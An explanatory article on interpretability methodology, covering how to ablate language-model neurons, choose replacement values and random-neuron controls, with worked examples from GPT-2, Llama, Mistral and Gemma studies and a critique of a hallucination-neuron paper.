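A neuron has separate input and output weights, so what it promotes can differ from what activates it. Match reports are full of scores, so a neuron that responds to sport could improve the model's predictions by making numerals more likely. Similarly, a neuron that responds to numbers could make "points" and "goals" more likely, since these words often follow a number.

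Silencing the first of these neurons would make the model worse at predicting scores in match reports. Someone who measured the loss only on those reports might wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to numbers rather than to sport. They could catch the mistake by also measuring the loss on numerals in finance reports, where it would hardly change.

A neuron's output weights don't always reveal its effect either, because its output also feeds into later layers, where other neurons may respond to it. This matters most for early neurons such as "Sports Fandom", whose output passes through eleven more layers before GPT-2 Small makes its prediction.

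The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that it can put the model in a state it would never reach on real text. Using the neuron's average activation avoids some of this problem, but the choice of texts to average over matters. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0 in sports text and 0.2 elsewhere, and 5 per cent of all text is about sport. Replacing its activation with the average over all text, 0.34, removes most of the sports signal. The sports-text average would leave that signal in place and make the neuron seem unimportant.

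A Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore labelled the two directions separately. They show one neuron whose activation is most negative on texts that mention Portland and Puget Sound, in the western United States, and most positive on texts with phrases such as "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast".

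A neuron's activation could be positive in sports text and negative near numbers. Setting it to zero everywhere would remove both signals, and the overall change in loss could be small even if each signal mattered. Researchers can separate the two by setting the activation to zero only at tokens where it is positive, then only where it is negative.

### Bible verses and decimals

Choi and colleagues wrote their labels partly so that people could search for neurons by meaning and change them as a group. In a 2024 study of why a model judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8, researchers at Transluce, the organisation that published the labels, silenced neurons with topical labels such as Bible verses.

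Such neurons might matter because 9:11 comes after 9:8 in the Bible. A model that treated the decimals 9.8 and 9.11 as chapter and verse would therefore put them in the wrong order. On this explanation, the neurons respond to a topic, and the topic interferes with the arithmetic.

The format of the numbers could explain the mistake equally well. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, as does section 9.11 of a contract after section 9.8. A neuron might respond to any two whole numbers with a punctuation mark between them. If the texts used for labelling contained many Bible references, these could fill the neuron's list of top texts, and it would get the label "Bible verses". Silencing it might then correct the comparison even though the neuron doesn't respond to religion.

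As with sports, neurons that respond to Bible verses could be responding to the topic or to the numbers. To find out which, researchers could record the neurons' activity on a Bible story without verse numbers and on a list of software versions. They could then silence the neurons that respond only to the story, and separately those that respond only to the version numbers, and see which group affects how the model compares decimals.

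Researchers should test the effect of silencing the neuron on several pairs of decimals, including pairs such as 9.1 and 9.85, where the number with more digits is larger. If silencing merely made the model favour the number with fewer digits, the model would still answer correctly on 9.8 and 9.11.

The labels are another reason for caution, because Choi and colleagues based them only on the texts that activated each neuron most strongly. A neuron could be strongly active on Bible verses and weakly active on decimals, and the weak activity could affect the answer. Researchers therefore need to check each neuron's activation on the prompt itself before using the neuron's label to explain the mistake.

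### Comparing the effect with other neurons

Silencing almost any neuron changes the loss a little, so researchers usually silence random neurons as well to see how large a change to expect by chance.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used this comparison for units that respond to language. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and selected the units with the clearest preference for sentences. In ten models, they silenced between 0.125 and 1 per cent of all units, starting with the most selective. They also silenced the same number of random units, using three random sets for each model. The units were entries in the vector after each layer, not neurons in the sense used for GPT-2 here.

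With 1 per cent of its language units silenced, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but with random units silenced, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog". On standard language tests, silencing the top 0.125 per cent lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

The team also tested the units on new texts that varied vocabulary and grammar separately: normal sentences, scrambled sentences, grammatical sentences with made-up words, and scrambled made-up words. The four passages about sport and numbers use the same design. The units' responses were similar to those of language areas in the human brain, which are most active on normal sentences and least active on scrambled made-up words.

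Random units are still an imperfect comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from all the remaining units in the model and don't report matching them to the language units by layer or activation size. Units selected for a large difference between two kinds of text may have unusually large activations, and setting those to zero disturbs the model more. This probably can't explain such a large gap, but it could matter for a single sports neuron with a small effect.

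The effects in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* were much smaller. The study re-examines the claim that a few neurons predict and influence a model's false answers. The researchers used a probe to select such neurons from the 348,160 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and did the same for its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They then silenced the selected neurons and compared the effects with those of silencing random neurons in the same layers.

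| Model and questions | Neurons silenced | Accuracy before | Selected neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 9 | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 7 | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

The figures support the study's conclusion that the selected neurons have a greater effect than random ones, but less strongly than the conclusion suggests. On general-knowledge questions, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, more than half as much. On biomedical questions, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points, a change twice the size. The study's significance test compares silencing the selected neurons with silencing none, so it doesn't test whether they differ from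 random neurons.

If these neurons produced false answers, silencing them should have made the model more accurate, but accuracy fell. The authors didn't check whether silencing harmed the model's other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the drop.

The researchers are more cautious about whether the behaviour has a unique location in the model. In three datasets, the probe selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared, on average, between 45 and 69 per cent of the neurons that appeared in either. With a different kind of probe, which spreads its weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top choices.

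If ten neurons become active together in match reports, a probe used to find a sports neuron may select only one of them. Silencing that neuron may have little effect because the other nine carry much the same information. A small effect would therefore not rule out that the neuron responds to sport.

Better controls would come from the same layer and have similar average activations in the test passages. They should also have output weights of similar size, as in Huang and Liu's test of the neuron that affected how often a model chose 17. Researchers also need enough of them. If N control neurons are silenced one at a time and k of them have at least as large an effect as the neuron under study, the chance of a result this extreme, if that neuron were just another control, is about

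p = (1 + k) / (1 + N)

However large the neuron's effect is, the lowest possible p is 0.25 with three controls and 0.01 with 99. Three random sets per model were enough for AlKhamissi and colleagues because they combined the results from ten models.

For the sports neuron, the most useful effect to compare is a difference between two rises in loss:

sports effect = (rise on sports words) − (rise on numerals)

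A neuron that damages predictions in general would raise both, and much of the damage would cancel out in the difference. It wouldn't cancel exactly, because some kinds of token are harder to predict than others and may be more sensitive to any disturbance. Calculating the same difference for every control neuron would show how large it tends to be when nothing about sport is involved.
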